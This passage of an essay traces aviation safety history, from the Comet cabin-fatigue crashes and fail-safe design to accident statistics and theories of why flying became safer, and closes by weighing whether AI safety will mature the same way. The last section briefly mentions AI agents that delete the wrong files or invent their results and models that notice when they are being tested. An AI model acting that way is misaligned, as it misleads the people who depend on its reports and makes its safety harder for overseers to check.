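| 2 May 1953 | G-ALYV | Near Calcutta | Climbing to 7,500 ft | – | 43 |
| 10 January 1954 | G-ALYP | Off Elba | About 27,000 ft | 1,290 | 35 |
| 8 April 1954 | G-ALYY | Off Naples | Near 35,000 ft | 900 | 21 |

The Calcutta aircraft broke up in a violent thunderstorm six minutes after takeoff. An Indian court blamed severe gusts or how the pilot handled them, and the British court later saw no good reason to disagree. The FAA nevertheless lists this Comet among those whose cabins had weakened. Cabin fatigue is a less likely cause here than in the other two cases, because the air at 7,500 feet is only about 3.6 pounds per square inch below sea-level pressure. At that height, the skin was carrying less than half the load it would carry at cruising height.

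The Elba aircraft was 20 minutes out of Rome when a radio message from its captain stopped in mid-sentence. BOAC suspended its Comet passenger flights, although the minister left the certificate in force. Engineers from BOAC, de Havilland and the Air Registration Board then listed everything that might have gone wrong. They thought fire was the most likely cause, and ordered changes to the engines, controls and wing. They did not strengthen the cabin, because de Havilland's 18,000 test cycles seemed to show that it was strong enough. The Registration Board's chairman, Lord Brabazon, assured the minister that the changes covered "every possibility that imagination has suggested".

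The minister also consulted a separate advisory Air Safety Board. Its members admitted that nobody had found a satisfactory cause, and that one fault might explain both the Calcutta and Elba crashes, but they still recommended that flights resume. Brabazon sat on this board too, so the advice came partly from someone whose organisation had approved the aircraft.

Comets resumed passenger flights on 23 March, 72 days after the Elba crash, by which time the Royal Navy had recovered only part of the wreckage. The Naples aircraft crashed 16 days later. BOAC grounded its fleet at once, and within four days the minister had withdrawn the certificate from all Comets.

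By then Comets had flown almost 25,000 hours and had three fatal break-ups. That is 12 per 100,000 hours, roughly 35 times the 1952 international airline rate of 0.35 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours. Per hour flown, a Comet pilot faced about the same risk as a US Air Force jet fighter pilot in 1952. Three crashes are too few to give a precise rate, but chance can't explain a gap this large.

### The tank at Farnborough

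The government gave the investigation to the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a state research centre at Farnborough directed by Sir Arnold Hall. Both aircraft had failed near the top of their climb out of Rome, and the changes after the Elba crash had made many other causes unlikely. On 18 April Hall decided to pressurise a whole cabin repeatedly.

His team pressurized the cabin with water, because water barely compresses and so stores little energy. A Comet cabin bursting under air pressure would have released as much energy as a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence. The engineers put the cabin of another Comet, G-ALYU, in a tank and filled both with water, so that the weight of the water inside did not distort the skin. They then pumped more water into the cabin to raise the pressure to *P*, and released it. Hydraulic rams bent the wings to imitate gusts. According to a newsreel script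 from Learning on Screen, the tank was 112 feet long, and each five-minute cycle simulated three hours of flying.

G-ALYU had made 1,230 pressurised flights before the test. After another 1,830 cycles in the tank, or 3,060 in all, its cabin split open from the corner of a window. The split came during one of the periodic checks at 1⅓*P*, but algae from the water had stained the crack, showing it had been open for several cycles. The tank did not reproduce engine vibration or the loads of takeoff and landing, so Percy Walker, who ran the structures department, thought 3,060 cycles might equal about 2,500 real flights. He told the inquiry that the cabins' total life would be "very short indeed", according to the Press Association's *Comet Inquiry*.

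Walter Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, was not fully convinced. He thought it improbable that two aircraft would both fail at about 1,000 flights if the average life was 3,000. Walker replied that structures built to the same drawings can differ in fatigue life by a factor of nine or more when the stress is high. The lives of the three cabins differed by a factor of 3.4. One test also couldn't show whether G-ALYU's cabin was typical or unusually strong.

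The wreckage provided better evidence. The researchers released wooden models from a balloon to work out how the pieces had fallen, then searched further back along the flight path. In August an Italian fishing boat trawled up a piece of the Elba aircraft's cabin roof containing two small windows for radio aerials. It had signs of fatigue at a bolt hole beside the corner of one window, and the tears in the metal showed that the cabin had first split there. Scratches and paint on the wings showed that pieces of cabin had hit them while the wings were still attached. Tye accepted that fatigue was the most probable cause once the investigators had ruled out every other cause. The sea off Naples was too deep to recover much wreckage, so the evidence for fatigue in that crash is its similarity to the Elba crash.

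### Why de Havilland's test misled

| Cabin | Cycles before failure | Highest earlier pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Naples aircraft | 900 | 1⅓*P* |
| Elba aircraft | 1,290 | 1⅓*P* |
| Farnborough tank | 3,060 | 1⅓*P* |
| De Havilland's test section | 18,000 | 2*P* |

Using gauges on the skin of G-ALYU, the Farnborough engineers estimated that the stress at the edge of a window corner was 43,000 pounds per square inch at the normal working pressure, about two-thirds of the breaking stress. De Havilland objected that its test section had survived twice that pressure, at which the stress by this estimate would have been 86,000 pounds per square inch, well above the breaking stress.

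The explanation is that the alloy stretches before it breaks. Suppose it starts to stretch permanently at a stress of 55,000. At 2*P* the metal at the corner yields and carries only 55,000, which is 31,000 less than the calculated 86,000. When the pressure drops, the surrounding skin springs back and squeezes the stretched metal, leaving it in compression at about 31,000. The FAA calls this process cold-working. The next time the cabin reaches *P*, the stress at the corner rises by 43,000 and peaks at only 12,000. The corners of a Comet in service, tested to 1⅓*P*, would barely have yielded, and the stress there would still have peaked at about 41,000 on every flight. These figures are simplified, but they show how one severe test could keep every later test from revealing a weakness.

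The court called this at least a partial explanation. The test section was also incomplete, and the stiff bulkhead closing its open end was near the windows under study, so it may have changed the stresses there.

De Havilland knew that the earlier test might have lengthened the section's life, but its chief structural engineer, Robert Harper, judged that 18,000 cycles left enough margin. The court thought this reasonable and found no negligence, because the company had followed good practice and exceeded the rules.

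That verdict is fair about the stresses, which nobody had measured. But the court's technical advisers described the variation between identical parts as widely known. If lives vary by a factor of nine, a cabin that lasts 18,000 cycles could be the strongest of its kind, and the weakest might last only 2,000. De Havilland's test could therefore justify a few hundred more flights, as Harper said, but not a life of 10,000 flights, even if the test cabin had been new.

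### Testing for cracks, and designing for them

During the inquiry, the Air Registration Board announced that it would test complete cabins in water tanks. Makers would have to supply at least two airframes of a new type, one for strength tests and one for fatigue tests. A British rule of July 1956 explicitly required a fatigue test on a complete cabin that had not been used for strength tests. Engineers also kept studying the old Comets, and *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows* (Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris, 1962) reported tests on another Comet I cabin.

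The tests were meant to make an existing approach, safe-life design, more reliable. In this approach, engineers estimate how many flights a part can survive, then repair or replace it before it reaches that number. The method depends on the estimate, and the Comet's was wrong by a factor of about ten.

Fail-safe design assumes that something will crack. The structure has several paths for the load, so if one part breaks, the others can carry the load until an inspector finds the damage. Designers also add features that stop or divert a crack in the skin before it can run the length of the cabin. This can make an aircraft heavier and more complicated, but it protects passengers even when engineers have underestimated the stress. American rules accepted the fail-safe approach as an alternative in 1956. Modern rules combine the two approaches in what engineers call damage tolerance, which requires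 an aircraft to stay safe with a crack of a given size long enough for scheduled inspections to find it.

Boeing designed the 707 to be fail-safe, but it is harder to say how much it learned from the Comet. The 707's prototype first flew in July 1954, within weeks of the failure in the tank, so Boeing had chosen its basic structure before anyone knew the cause. But the production aircraft was still years from service, and in February 1955 the British government published the stresses, the test methods and photographs of the cracks. De Havilland's competitors could use all of it without having suffered the crashes or done the research. De Havilland thickened the cabin skin and redesigned the windows, and its Comet 4 began crossing the Atlantic in October 1958, three weeks before Pan American's 707.

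### The next jets

The first passenger deaths on a Comet came exactly a year after it entered service. The 707 carried passengers for more than two years before its first passenger deaths, in a crash at Brussels in February 1961 that killed all 72 people on board.

Early jets were riskier for their crews than the passenger figures suggest. Some crews had already died while learning to fly them. In August 1959 an American Airlines 707 crashed at Calverton, New York, while practising landings with two engines throttled back, killing all five on board. In October a Braniff 707 on a training flight near Arlington, Washington, rolled so violently that it lost engines, and four of the eight on board died. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) counts 42 fatal accidents since 1959 on training, test, ferry and similar flights, and none in the last ten years.

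Designers could still miss dangers other than fatigue. Two Lockheed Electras, a new type with turbine-driven propellers, lost wings in September 1959 and March 1960, killing 97 people. Investigators traced the crashes to a vibration that could build up between the engines and the wing. The Electra was certified, and the lessons of the Comet did not apply to that fault.

Boeing's worldwide figures also allow a comparison between early and later jets. They count accidents that killed someone and destroyed the aircraft.

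| Jet types | Fatal hull losses | Per million departures |
|---|---|---|
| Retired types, including the 707, DC-8, Comet and Caravelle | 211 | 3.04 |
| Boeing 727 | 55 | 0.72 |
| Boeing 737-100 and -200 | 51 | 0.87 |
| Boeing 737-600 to -900 | 11 | 0.08 |

The retired types had about 38 times the accident rate of the 737s introduced in the late 1990s. The retired group also includes some later and safer aircraft, such as the Lockheed L-1011, so the figure for the first jets alone is probably higher. The gap reflects more than aircraft design, because the newer 737s also flew with better airports, training and air traffic control. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* names the technology of each new generation as a key reason for the falling rate, though Airbus has an interest in selling new aircraft.

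### The 1-in-25,000 figure

Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, use aviation to argue that regulation helps innovation. They write that a passenger in the United States or Canada in 1959 faced a 1-in-25,000 chance of a fatal crash on each departure. They credit regulation with helping to cut that risk more than a thousandfold since then, to 1 in 29 million. Both figures come from the insurer Allianz's *Global aviation safety study 2014* (2014).

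The 1959 figure of 1 fatal accident in 25,000 flights can't apply to airlines in general. American airlines of all kinds flew 1,130 million miles in 1960 and had 17 fatal accidents, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics. If the average flight covered 300 miles, they made about 3.8 million flights, and about 1 in 220,000 had a fatal accident. At the 1959 rate, there would have been about 150 fatal accidents.

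The figure probably comes from an earlier edition of Boeing's statistics, which start in 1959 and cover only jets. American jets had two fatal crashes that year, at Calverton and Arlington, both on training flights without paying passengers. If they made about 50,000 departures, which is plausible for a fleet that had just entered service, the rate comes to 1 in 25,000. Allianz's *How aviation safety has improved* (2015) adds that the rate fell below two per million departures within ten years. A twentyfold fall that fast makes sense for a new type of aircraft with a tiny starting fleet, but the airlines as a whole did not improve that quickly.

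Starting from 1 in 220,000, the improvement to 1 in 29 million is about 130-fold. Even this comparison mixes two measures, because the older figure is a flight's chance of having a fatal accident and the modern one is a passenger's chance of dying.

### Were jets safer than piston airliners?

The Comet I was far more dangerous than the piston airliners it competed with. For the jets that followed from 1958, the comparison depends on the unit used to measure risk. American airlines flew mostly propeller aircraft in 1960 and mostly jets by 1970. The hourly rate for 1960 below assumes an average speed of 240 mph.

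| US airlines, all kinds | 1960 | 1965 | 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal accidents per 100 million aircraft-miles | 1.50 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Fatal accidents per 100,000 hours | about 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.12 |

The rate fell fivefold per mile but only threefold per hour, because average speeds rose to about 415 mph. Each year had only 8 to 17 fatal accidents, so the single-year rates are rough. Since the domestic death rate per hour barely changed between 1952 and 1964, an hour in an early jet was probably about as dangerous as an hour in a piston airliner.

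Jets look safer per flight. Barnett's figure for domestic jet flights in the 1960s is about one death per million, compared with 2.2 per million passengers on American domestic airlines in 1952–58, when nearly all of them flew propeller aircraft. The older figure is per trip, which could include more than one flight, so the gap per flight was smaller.

The worldwide record supports the same conclusion. The retired jets had 3.04 fatal hull losses per million departures, fewer than the 4.5 fatal accidents per million flights that American airlines had in 1960, even though many of the jets flew for airlines with much worse safety records. The comparison is imperfect because fatal hull losses and fatal accidents are slightly different measures, and because the jets' rate includes decades of later flying, when the rest of the aviation system was safer.

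From 1958, then, jets were clearly safer than piston airliners per mile, probably safer per flight, and at first no safer per hour. Passengers on the first Comets had faced a much higher risk, but so few people flew on them that it didn't show in the industry's averages.

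## What made the accident rate fall?

Any explanation has to fit the dates. The death rate on American domestic airlines fell steeply before 1933, rose in the mid-1930s, and dropped sharply in 1939 and again in 1952. The risk per hour then stayed flat until 1964.

Foreign airlines and the large irregular carriers shared the 1952 drop, so a cause that affected only American scheduled airlines can't explain all of it.

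### Rules and inspection

The timing of federal rules only partly supports the idea that they made the accident rate fall. The rate fell steeply after the first rules took effect at the end of 1926, but the Post Office's airmail had already become far safer between 1921 and 1925, when no federal aviation law was in force. The next important rules, the instrument rating of 1933 and the limits on single-engined airliners of 1934, came just before the bad years of 1936 and 1937.

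Comparisons between groups of airlines also give mixed evidence on whether regulation made flying safer. Irregular carriers flew under lighter rules and were far more dangerous than scheduled airlines, yet Britain had regulated its airlines for longer than the United States and had a much higher death rate. The airlines in both comparisons differed in money, aircraft and routes. American rules are also a poor explanation for the 1952 drop. Foreign airlines bought American aircraft built to those rules, but the irregular carriers improved too, and they mostly flew old military transports.

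Rules probably helped mainly by bringing weak airlines up to the standard of good ones. The 1934 limits on single-engined airliners, for example, followed what the DC-2 could already do. This would narrow the gap between airlines without causing a sudden fall in the average accident rate.

### Better engines and aircraft

An airline would want a reliable engine even if nobody feared a crash, because a breakdown means repairs and a cancelled flight. Airlines bought the DC-3 largely because it was fast and cheap to run. If improvements that airlines wanted for commercial reasons cut the death rate, it should have fallen as new aircraft spread, perhaps after a few years in which crews and mechanics got used to them.

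The dates fit if the delay is about five years. The rate rose while the DC-2 and DC-3 were arriving and fell in 1939. The big four-engined airliners began arriving in 1946, about six years before 1952, and airlines in many countries flew them, which would account for the shared drop. But an explanation that allows a delay of unknown length can fit almost any date.

Differences in aircraft also can't explain why some operators were safer than others. American military transports resembled airliners but did not share the airlines' improvement in safety in the 1950s. The psychologist James Reason (1997) pointed out in *Engineering a Safety Culture* that the risk to passengers in 1995 varied by a factor of 42 between airlines, even though airlines around the world flew much the same aircraft with crews trained to similar standards.

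### Insurers, passengers and lawsuits

The engineer Jerome Lederer is the best example of commercial pressure at work. The Post Office hired him in 1926, when fire was killing many mail pilots who might otherwise have survived their crashes. His films of test crashes showed fuel spilling onto the hot exhaust manifold and igniting. He then redesigned the aircraft and published his first safety bulletin, according to the National Academies' *Jerome Fox Lederer*.

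From 1929 to 1940 Lederer was chief engineer of Aero Insurance Underwriters, in charge of preventing losses. Embry-Riddle's *series descriptions and preliminary inventory* of his papers lists the safety bulletins that the firm sent out. An insurer has good reason to pay for such work, because it collects premiums in advance and keeps what it would have paid out for each crash that doesn't happen. It also sees the losses of many operators and can pass on to one client what it learned from another's accident.

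Insurers may have helped make flying safer, but safer aircraft may also have attracted insurers. Three pools of insurers formed to cover American aviation in 1928–29, just before the accident rate fell steeply, and Rosenkrans (2007), in *Premium Influence (Expanded Version)*, notes that some early airlines had insurance arranged before they existed. But Bogardus (2005) describes aircraft as becoming more reliable and insurable after the First World War, which led the Travelers company to offer a comprehensive policy in May 1919.

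Insurance premiums probably gave airlines only a weak incentive to fly more safely. Aviation made up a very small part of casualty insurance, according to Comstock's *Aviation Casualty Insurance*. Even in the early 1950s, aircraft and their uses varied too much, and designs changed too fast, for insurers to base premiums on accident statistics. A careful airline therefore had no guarantee of a much lower premium. If insurers made flying safer, they did it mainly through engineers like Lederer.

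Passengers could avoid dangerous airlines, and their loss of confidence helped drive the Fokker F-10A out of service after Knute Rockne's death. But irregular carriers kept selling cheap tickets at several times the risk. Their passengers may not have known this, since airlines avoided discussing safety. In 1979 the Washington Monthly described an unwritten agreement among airlines not to mention safety in their advertising. When Pacific Airlines hired a humorist to reassure nervous passengers, the executives responsible lost their jobs.

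Lawsuits seem an even weaker explanation for the fall in the accident rate. The Warsaw Convention of 1929 normally capped an international airline's liability for a passenger's death at about $8,300. In the United States, the 1934 law that required the government to publish the causes of crashes also kept the government's findings out of court.

Economists have measured some of these pressures, though mostly in later decades. Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman found in 1988 that a fatal crash cost an airline's shareholders about 1 percent of the company's value on average, and that passengers hardly reacted to crashes before deregulation in 1978. Nancy Rose found in 1990 that lower profits were associated with higher accident rates among 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986, particularly the smaller ones. These results suggest that an airline's ability to pay for safety mattered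 more than its fear of losing customers.

Rose's finding fits the late 1930s fairly well. In 1938 Congress put fares and routes under federal control, which sheltered the scheduled airlines from price competition, and the death rate fell the next year. The irregular carriers, which relied on undercutting those fares, had a much worse safety record. But competition doesn't have to ruin safety. Ten years after deregulation, American commercial aviation still had one of the best safety records in the world, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Safe Skies for Tomorrow* (1988).

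### Learning from wreckage

The journalist James Fallows, in *learning from disasters*, credits American aviation's safety to its habit of correcting itself after accidents. Individual accidents support his view well. The Comet crashes changed how engineers test cabins, and the crash of Boeing's Model 299 led pilots to adopt checklists.

The dates fit less well, because the steep fall before 1933 came while the Commerce Department was keeping the causes of crashes from the public, and the death rate rose after Congress made it publish them. The thesis that independent investigators made sustained improvement possible has a similar problem with dates.

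Finding the cause of an accident helps prevent another only if someone fixes the problem. On 12 June 1972 a badly designed latch let a cargo door blow off a DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario, and the sudden loss of cabin pressure cut most of the controls. The pilot landed by adjusting the engines' thrust. Investigators urged the FAA to order a repair on every DC-10, but the agency settled for a gentlemen's agreement with the manufacturer. On 3 March 1974 the same kind of latch failed on a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, killing all 346 people on board.

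Devices that warn pilots they are about to fly into the ground took a similar course. Investigators repeatedly asked the FAA to require them on airliners, and the FAA replied that the devices needed more study. On 1 December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing 92 people, and the FAA adopted the rule two weeks later. Washington Monthly called this the "blood-on-the-runway" approach. Because the delays vary, learning from accidents should produce many small improvements spread over years, which would be hard to see in a yearly average.

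A better test is whether each type of accident becomes less common once people understand it. Midair collisions had not become less common by 1958, although everyone knew that pilots in fast aircraft might not see each other in time.

### Downer's argument from service experience

The sociologist John Downer (2024) instead argues in *Rational Accidents* that airliners became so reliable because their designs changed slowly while large fleets built up long experience in service.

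He begins with what engineers would have to prove. Modern regulators expect a critical system on an airliner to go at least a billion hours, on average, before it fails. If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that a test lasting *T* hours shows no failure is

$$e^{-\lambda T}$$

Downer (2017) points out in *The Aviation Paradox* that one unit running day and night would take 114,000 years to complete a billion hours. Even a test that long would be too short, because a system that averages one failure per billion hours would get through it without a failure 37 percent of the time. Testers need about 3 billion hours without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the true rate is no worse than one per billion hours.

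| Units on test, running nonstop | Time to reach 1 billion hours | Time to reach 3 billion hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 114,000 years | 342,000 years |
| 100 | 1,140 years | 3,420 years |
| 10,000 | 11 years | 34 years |

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli used a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Testing ten thousand units at once against that target would take 114 years, and they noted that budgets rarely allow more than ten units.

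Testing couldn't have proved that a new airliner met even the safety level of the 1950s. The world's scheduled airlines had a fatal accident about every 285,000 hours in 1958. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a new type was no worse would take about 855,000 hours without a fatal accident, or nearly a century of nonstop flying by one aircraft. A fleet of 300 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would fly that many hours in about a year, but with passengers on board. The Comets had flown only about 3 percent of the 855,000 hours when the British government withdrew their certificate of airworthiness.

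Engineers try to get around this with redundancy, as in a twin-engine plane that can fly on one engine. They can confirm by testing that a unit has a 1-in-10,000 chance of failing on a flight. If two such units fail independently, the chance of losing both is 1 in 100 million. But if one failure in a hundred has a cause that also disables the other unit, the chance of losing both is about 1 in a million, a hundred times higher. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) opens with an incident in June 1982, when volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 over Indonesia. Its other examples include birds, which fly in flocks and can hit several engines at once.

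Tests have a further weakness, which Downer calls the problem of relevance. A test shows what will happen in service only if it copies every feature of the real world that matters, and engineers can't be sure which features those are. To check that an engine can survive swallowing a bird, they fire birds into it from a cannon. They use freshly killed birds, because thawed ones have lost moisture, and they still argue about the right species, number and speed. De Havilland's test of the Comet's cabin also failed to copy a feature that mattered.

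Regulators' predictions of how safe new airliners will be have mostly come true, although by this reasoning nobody should be able to make such predictions reliably. Downer credits experience with earlier airliners rather than tests and calculations. Regulators know how those airliners performed over millions of hours, and a new one is so similar that it will probably perform about as well. Manufacturers investigate each failure, correct the design, and keep the rest of it stable so that old lessons still apply. They also let the armed forces try new technology first, and military aircraft flew with electronic controls and composite materials for decades before airliners had them.

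Concorde is Downer's test case, because it was a radically new design. It had one fatal crash in about 50,000 flights, a rate of 20 per million, compared with 3.04 fatal hull losses per million departures for the retired early jets. One crash is weak evidence, though, because an aircraft as safe as those early jets would have had a 14 percent chance of at least one such crash in 50,000 flights.

If Downer is right, new kinds of aircraft should be dangerous at first and become safer with use. The record before 1958 fits this pattern, since Lundberg saw such a "learning period" in most new types.

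His account explains the overall fall before 1958 less well, because risk fell most while designs were changing fastest, from wooden biplanes to pressurised metal airliners. This doesn't necessarily contradict his account. In a later essay, *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer explains that every tenfold gain in reliability requires engineers to anticipate events ten times as rare. He notes in a book review that American commercial aircraft had 51 fatal accidents in 1929, about one per million miles. Fog, failed engines and unlit routes were killing people then, and nobody needed a huge fleet to identify those dangers. Service experience became essential only when the remaining causes were too rare for anyone to foresee.

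Learning from rare failures also takes a long time. Butler and Finelli looked at a program whose chance of failing on each input fell from 98 percent to less than 0.1 percent as programmers removed its first six bugs. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the one-in-a-billion target, and the last of these would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear. In aviation, traffic growth raised the death toll but also sped up this learning. Average loads and speeds imply that American domestic airlines flew roughly 3.5 million hours in 1958, compared with about 400,000 in 1935, so a rare fault was likely to appear about eight times sooner.

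Downer's argument also implies that rules explain only part of the fall in the accident rate. Regulators could demand closer study of a new design than of a light modification, but they could never fully define what counted as light. Safety therefore also depended on manufacturers choosing caution, even when they expected a bolder design to sell better.

### Perrow on why aviation learned

The sociologist Charles Perrow argues in *Normal Accidents* that some accidents are inevitable. In a complex system, small faults can combine in ways that nobody foresaw. If the system is also tightly coupled, so that each step quickly triggers the next, operators have no time to stop the trouble spreading. His main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979.

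Aircraft are complex and tightly coupled too, but Perrow thinks that aviation became less so. Jet engines are mechanically simpler than piston engines. Separation rules and narrow routes gave air traffic control more slack, so one aircraft's mistake was less likely to become another's emergency. Neither change can explain the drops of 1939 and 1952, because jets arrived later and controllers did not separate most traffic until after 1958. Both changes fit better with the fall in risk per hour during the late 1960s.

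Perrow also names three reasons preventable accidents keep happening: pressure to produce, investigators with something to protect, and owners who can pass the cost of accidents to the public. Airlines faced all three, but less severely than many industries. Pilots died in the same crashes as their passengers, and in 1919 they went on strike over orders to fly in bad weather. Insurers wanted fewer claims, and investigators slowly gained independence. According to a summary of Perrow's book by the internet research group CAIDA, he thinks air transport works well because its diverse interests and its technological changes support one another.

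How much engineers can learn from an accident also depends on its cause. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, argues that they learn little from the freak combinations of failures Perrow described, because the same combination will rarely recur. An accident caused by a mistaken engineering belief can recur in every aircraft that depends on that belief, so finding the mistake protects the whole fleet.

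Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737, lost an 18-foot section of its cabin over Hawaii in April 1988. Boeing had divided the skin into ten-inch panels, separated by strips that it expected to stop cracks and keep any tear small. Corrosion and fatigue had weakened so much of the skin that the strips did not stop the tear. One flight attendant died, and engineers learned that a safeguard they trusted could fail.

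### Why nobody can divide up the credit

Several possible causes changed at once around each drop. The year before May 1939 brought a new regulator, the Air Safety Board, federal control of fares, modernised airways and another year's experience of the DC-3. Lederer worked in most of the areas that might explain the falling accident rate. After his years with the mail and the insurers, he ran the Civil Aeronautics Board's safety bureau, directed a wartime programme that trained 10,000 pilots and 35,000 mechanics, returned to insurance, and founded the Flight Safety Foundation in 1947.

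The effects of different causes also multiply, so even perfect records would not give each cause a fixed share of the credit. Suppose engine failures kill 100 people a year. Better engines halve the number of failures, and a rule requiring aircraft to be able to keep flying with one engine out halves the deaths per failure. Together they cut deaths to 25 a year. Whichever came first gets credit for saving 50 people a year, and the other for saving 25.

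Some missing evidence could still narrow the possible explanations. Accident rates by cause, for each type of aircraft and each year after it entered service, would help separate the effect of growing experience from that of better design. Historians could also use the dates when each airline adopted a device or procedure. If early adopters' accident rates fell sooner than those of other airlines flying the same aircraft over similar routes, the device or procedure probably caused the difference. Insurers' files could show whether clients that followed Lederer's bulletins had fewer claims than clients that ignored them.

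Evidence about flights that ended safely is the hardest to find. Perrow complains that investigators who find conditions A and B at the scene of an accident blame them without checking how often both were present when nothing went wrong. A crash report from 1936 might list ice and a tired pilot, but nobody counted how many tired pilots flew through ice that winter and landed safely.

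## Who expects AI safety to mature as aviation safety did?

Airlines wanted reliable engines for commercial reasons, and the same engines made flying safer. Some AI researchers and executives expect AI to improve in the same way, with safety advancing as part of capability rather than having to catch up with it. An AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself, such as editing files or running programs) is a poor product if it deletes the wrong file or invents its results. A developer who fixes those faults makes the agent both safer and easier to sell. Proponents of this view also expect customers to pay more for reliability as they use AI for more important work, so spending on safety should rise with the stakes.

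In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Windows on Theory, 2025), Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist and OpenAI researcher, describes the argument that AI safety will mature as aviation safety did, but rejects most of it. Its best-known defenders are Yann LeCun and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, though each defends only part of it.

### LeCun and the turbojet

LeCun has compared AI safety to ordinary engineering since at least 2016. *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes a Facebook post in which LeCun wrote that robots could take over the world only after "many stupid engineering mistakes", like building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine and no brakes. In June 2023, according to TechSpot, he told the BBC that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. He added that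 "if you realize it's not safe you just don't build it".

That year he also told TIME that people who feared a sudden AI takeover were imagining engineers who would fill an untested transatlantic jet with a thousand passengers. In May 2024 a researcher leaving OpenAI called for work on controlling AI far smarter than people, according to Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*. LeCun answered in a post on X that this was like worrying in 1925 about how to control airliners that flew near the speed of sound. Nobody could have made such aircraft safe before the turbojet and the first nonstop Atlantic crossing, he argued, and engineers later did it without a "magical recipe for safety". (The first nonstop crossing was in 1919, but his argument doesn't depend on the date.)

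Aviation history partly supports LeCun on timing. Engineers could not write useful rules for an aircraft's handling until they had learned which measurements mattered to pilots, and that took about twenty years of flight tests. But early safety work isn't wasted if it applies to many designs. Much of what protected the first jet passengers existed before jet airliners, including radio beams, weather reports, accident investigators and the rule that an airliner must be able to keep flying after an engine fails.

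His advice not to build unsafe machines helps only when the builder knows about the danger. The danger is much easier to judge for an untested jet with a thousand people on board than it was for the Comet. De Havilland's tests had convinced both the company and the regulator that the Comet was safe, and the aircraft flew again after the second crash although nobody knew the cause.

LeCun's optimism also applies to a kind of AI that does not exist yet. He told TIME that developers could hard-wire objectives into a system so that it could not produce output that broke its guardrails, and that writing the guardrails would be somewhat like writing laws for people. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said that AI should be safe "by design, not by fine-tuning", which is further training that adjusts a model after its main training. He said that large language models, which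 power today's chatbots and agents, rely on fine-tuning. So the turbojet comparison is no reason to think that current models will mature into safe ones, and LeCun doesn't claim that they will. In April 2026 he said that almost no current agents could predict the results of their own actions, and that this "might be dangerous", according to Brown University (2026).

LeCun did not make the aircraft comparison in his longest recent statement, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with a Google executive published in the journal *Daedalus*. He had no doubt that machines would eventually match people in every domain, but thought this would take several conceptual breakthroughs. He said people would stay in charge, much as a professor directs doctoral students who may be cleverer: "we will still be their boss." He did not explain what would keep the machines obedient,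 and he himself noted that a doctoral student is supposed to become independent in the end.

His best example of capability producing safety was automatic emergency braking. Neural networks that recognise images made it possible, and he credited it with cutting frontal collisions by 40 percent. Europe has since made it compulsory, requiring what the best products already did, as American regulators had done with engines after the DC-2.

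Timing is the hardest part of the comparison for LeCun. He says airliners took decades to become safe. But in an undated conference session he was optimistic that human-level AI could arrive within five to ten years, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*. If both claims are right, AI engineers would need to learn several times faster than aircraft engineers did, or the safe design would have to work almost from the start.

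### Huang and more computing power

Huang wants AI to advance quickly for the sake of safety. "Safety requires technology", he told Goldman Sachs in 2023, pointing out that modern cars are much safer than old ones because technology advanced. His AI example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. OpenAI used the method to make ChatGPT's answers more accurate and appropriate. He expected existing regulators to handle AI in their own industries, such as the FAA for aircraft.

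By December 2025 Huang was arguing that this had happened. *AI Is Becoming Safer, Not Scarier, Nvidia CEO Tells Joe Rogan* (Ticong, 2025) reports his claim that recent systems had become 100 times more capable and that the extra computing power went into reasoning. Models, he said, now broke problems into steps, checked whether they were certain, and did more research if they weren't. He also thought that any developer's lead would be small, "a click ahead, not a galaxy ahead", so powerful systems could check one another.

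Huang sells the chips that provide this computing power, so he has an interest in this view, as Airbus does in crediting new aircraft for safer flying. Some people without that interest partly agree with him. Gradual progress gives researchers time to correct mistakes between versions, and Barak counts it as good news that developers can use models to monitor other models. But Huang treats accuracy and safety as the same thing. A model that reasons better will make fewer mistakes, and it will also be better at noticing when it is being tested, which can make its safety harder to check.

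### Barak's reply

Barak sees "some truth" in the optimists' case, because an agent that can't be trusted isn't much use. But he objects that markets and institutions take time to adapt, and gives the example of MD5, a method for checking that nobody has altered a file. Researchers knew of weaknesses in it in 1996 and practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems were still using it in 2020.

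Barak's main example is aviation, where everybody had a strong interest in safety. Commercial flying now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, but deaths per passenger-kilometre took 50 years to fall about a hundredfold, or about 2.5-fold per decade. American domestic airlines improved faster between the mid-1930s and the mid-1950s, cutting their death rate per passenger-mile about fourfold per decade. Barak expected AI to match human experts within two to four years of January 2025, and compared the whole change to going from bicycles to spaceships in ten years. Compared with a change that fast, a fourfold or even tenfold improvement in safety over the decade would be small.

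However, years may be the wrong thing to compare. Engineers learn from flights and failures, and can do so quickly. Between 1910 and 1912, the miles flown worldwide grew about twentyfold and the death rate per mile fell about fourfold. AI developers release new versions every few months, and each version does a huge number of tasks, so common faults should show up quickly. Barak's point about institutions still holds, because a legislature or a standards committee doesn't work faster when the technology develops faster.

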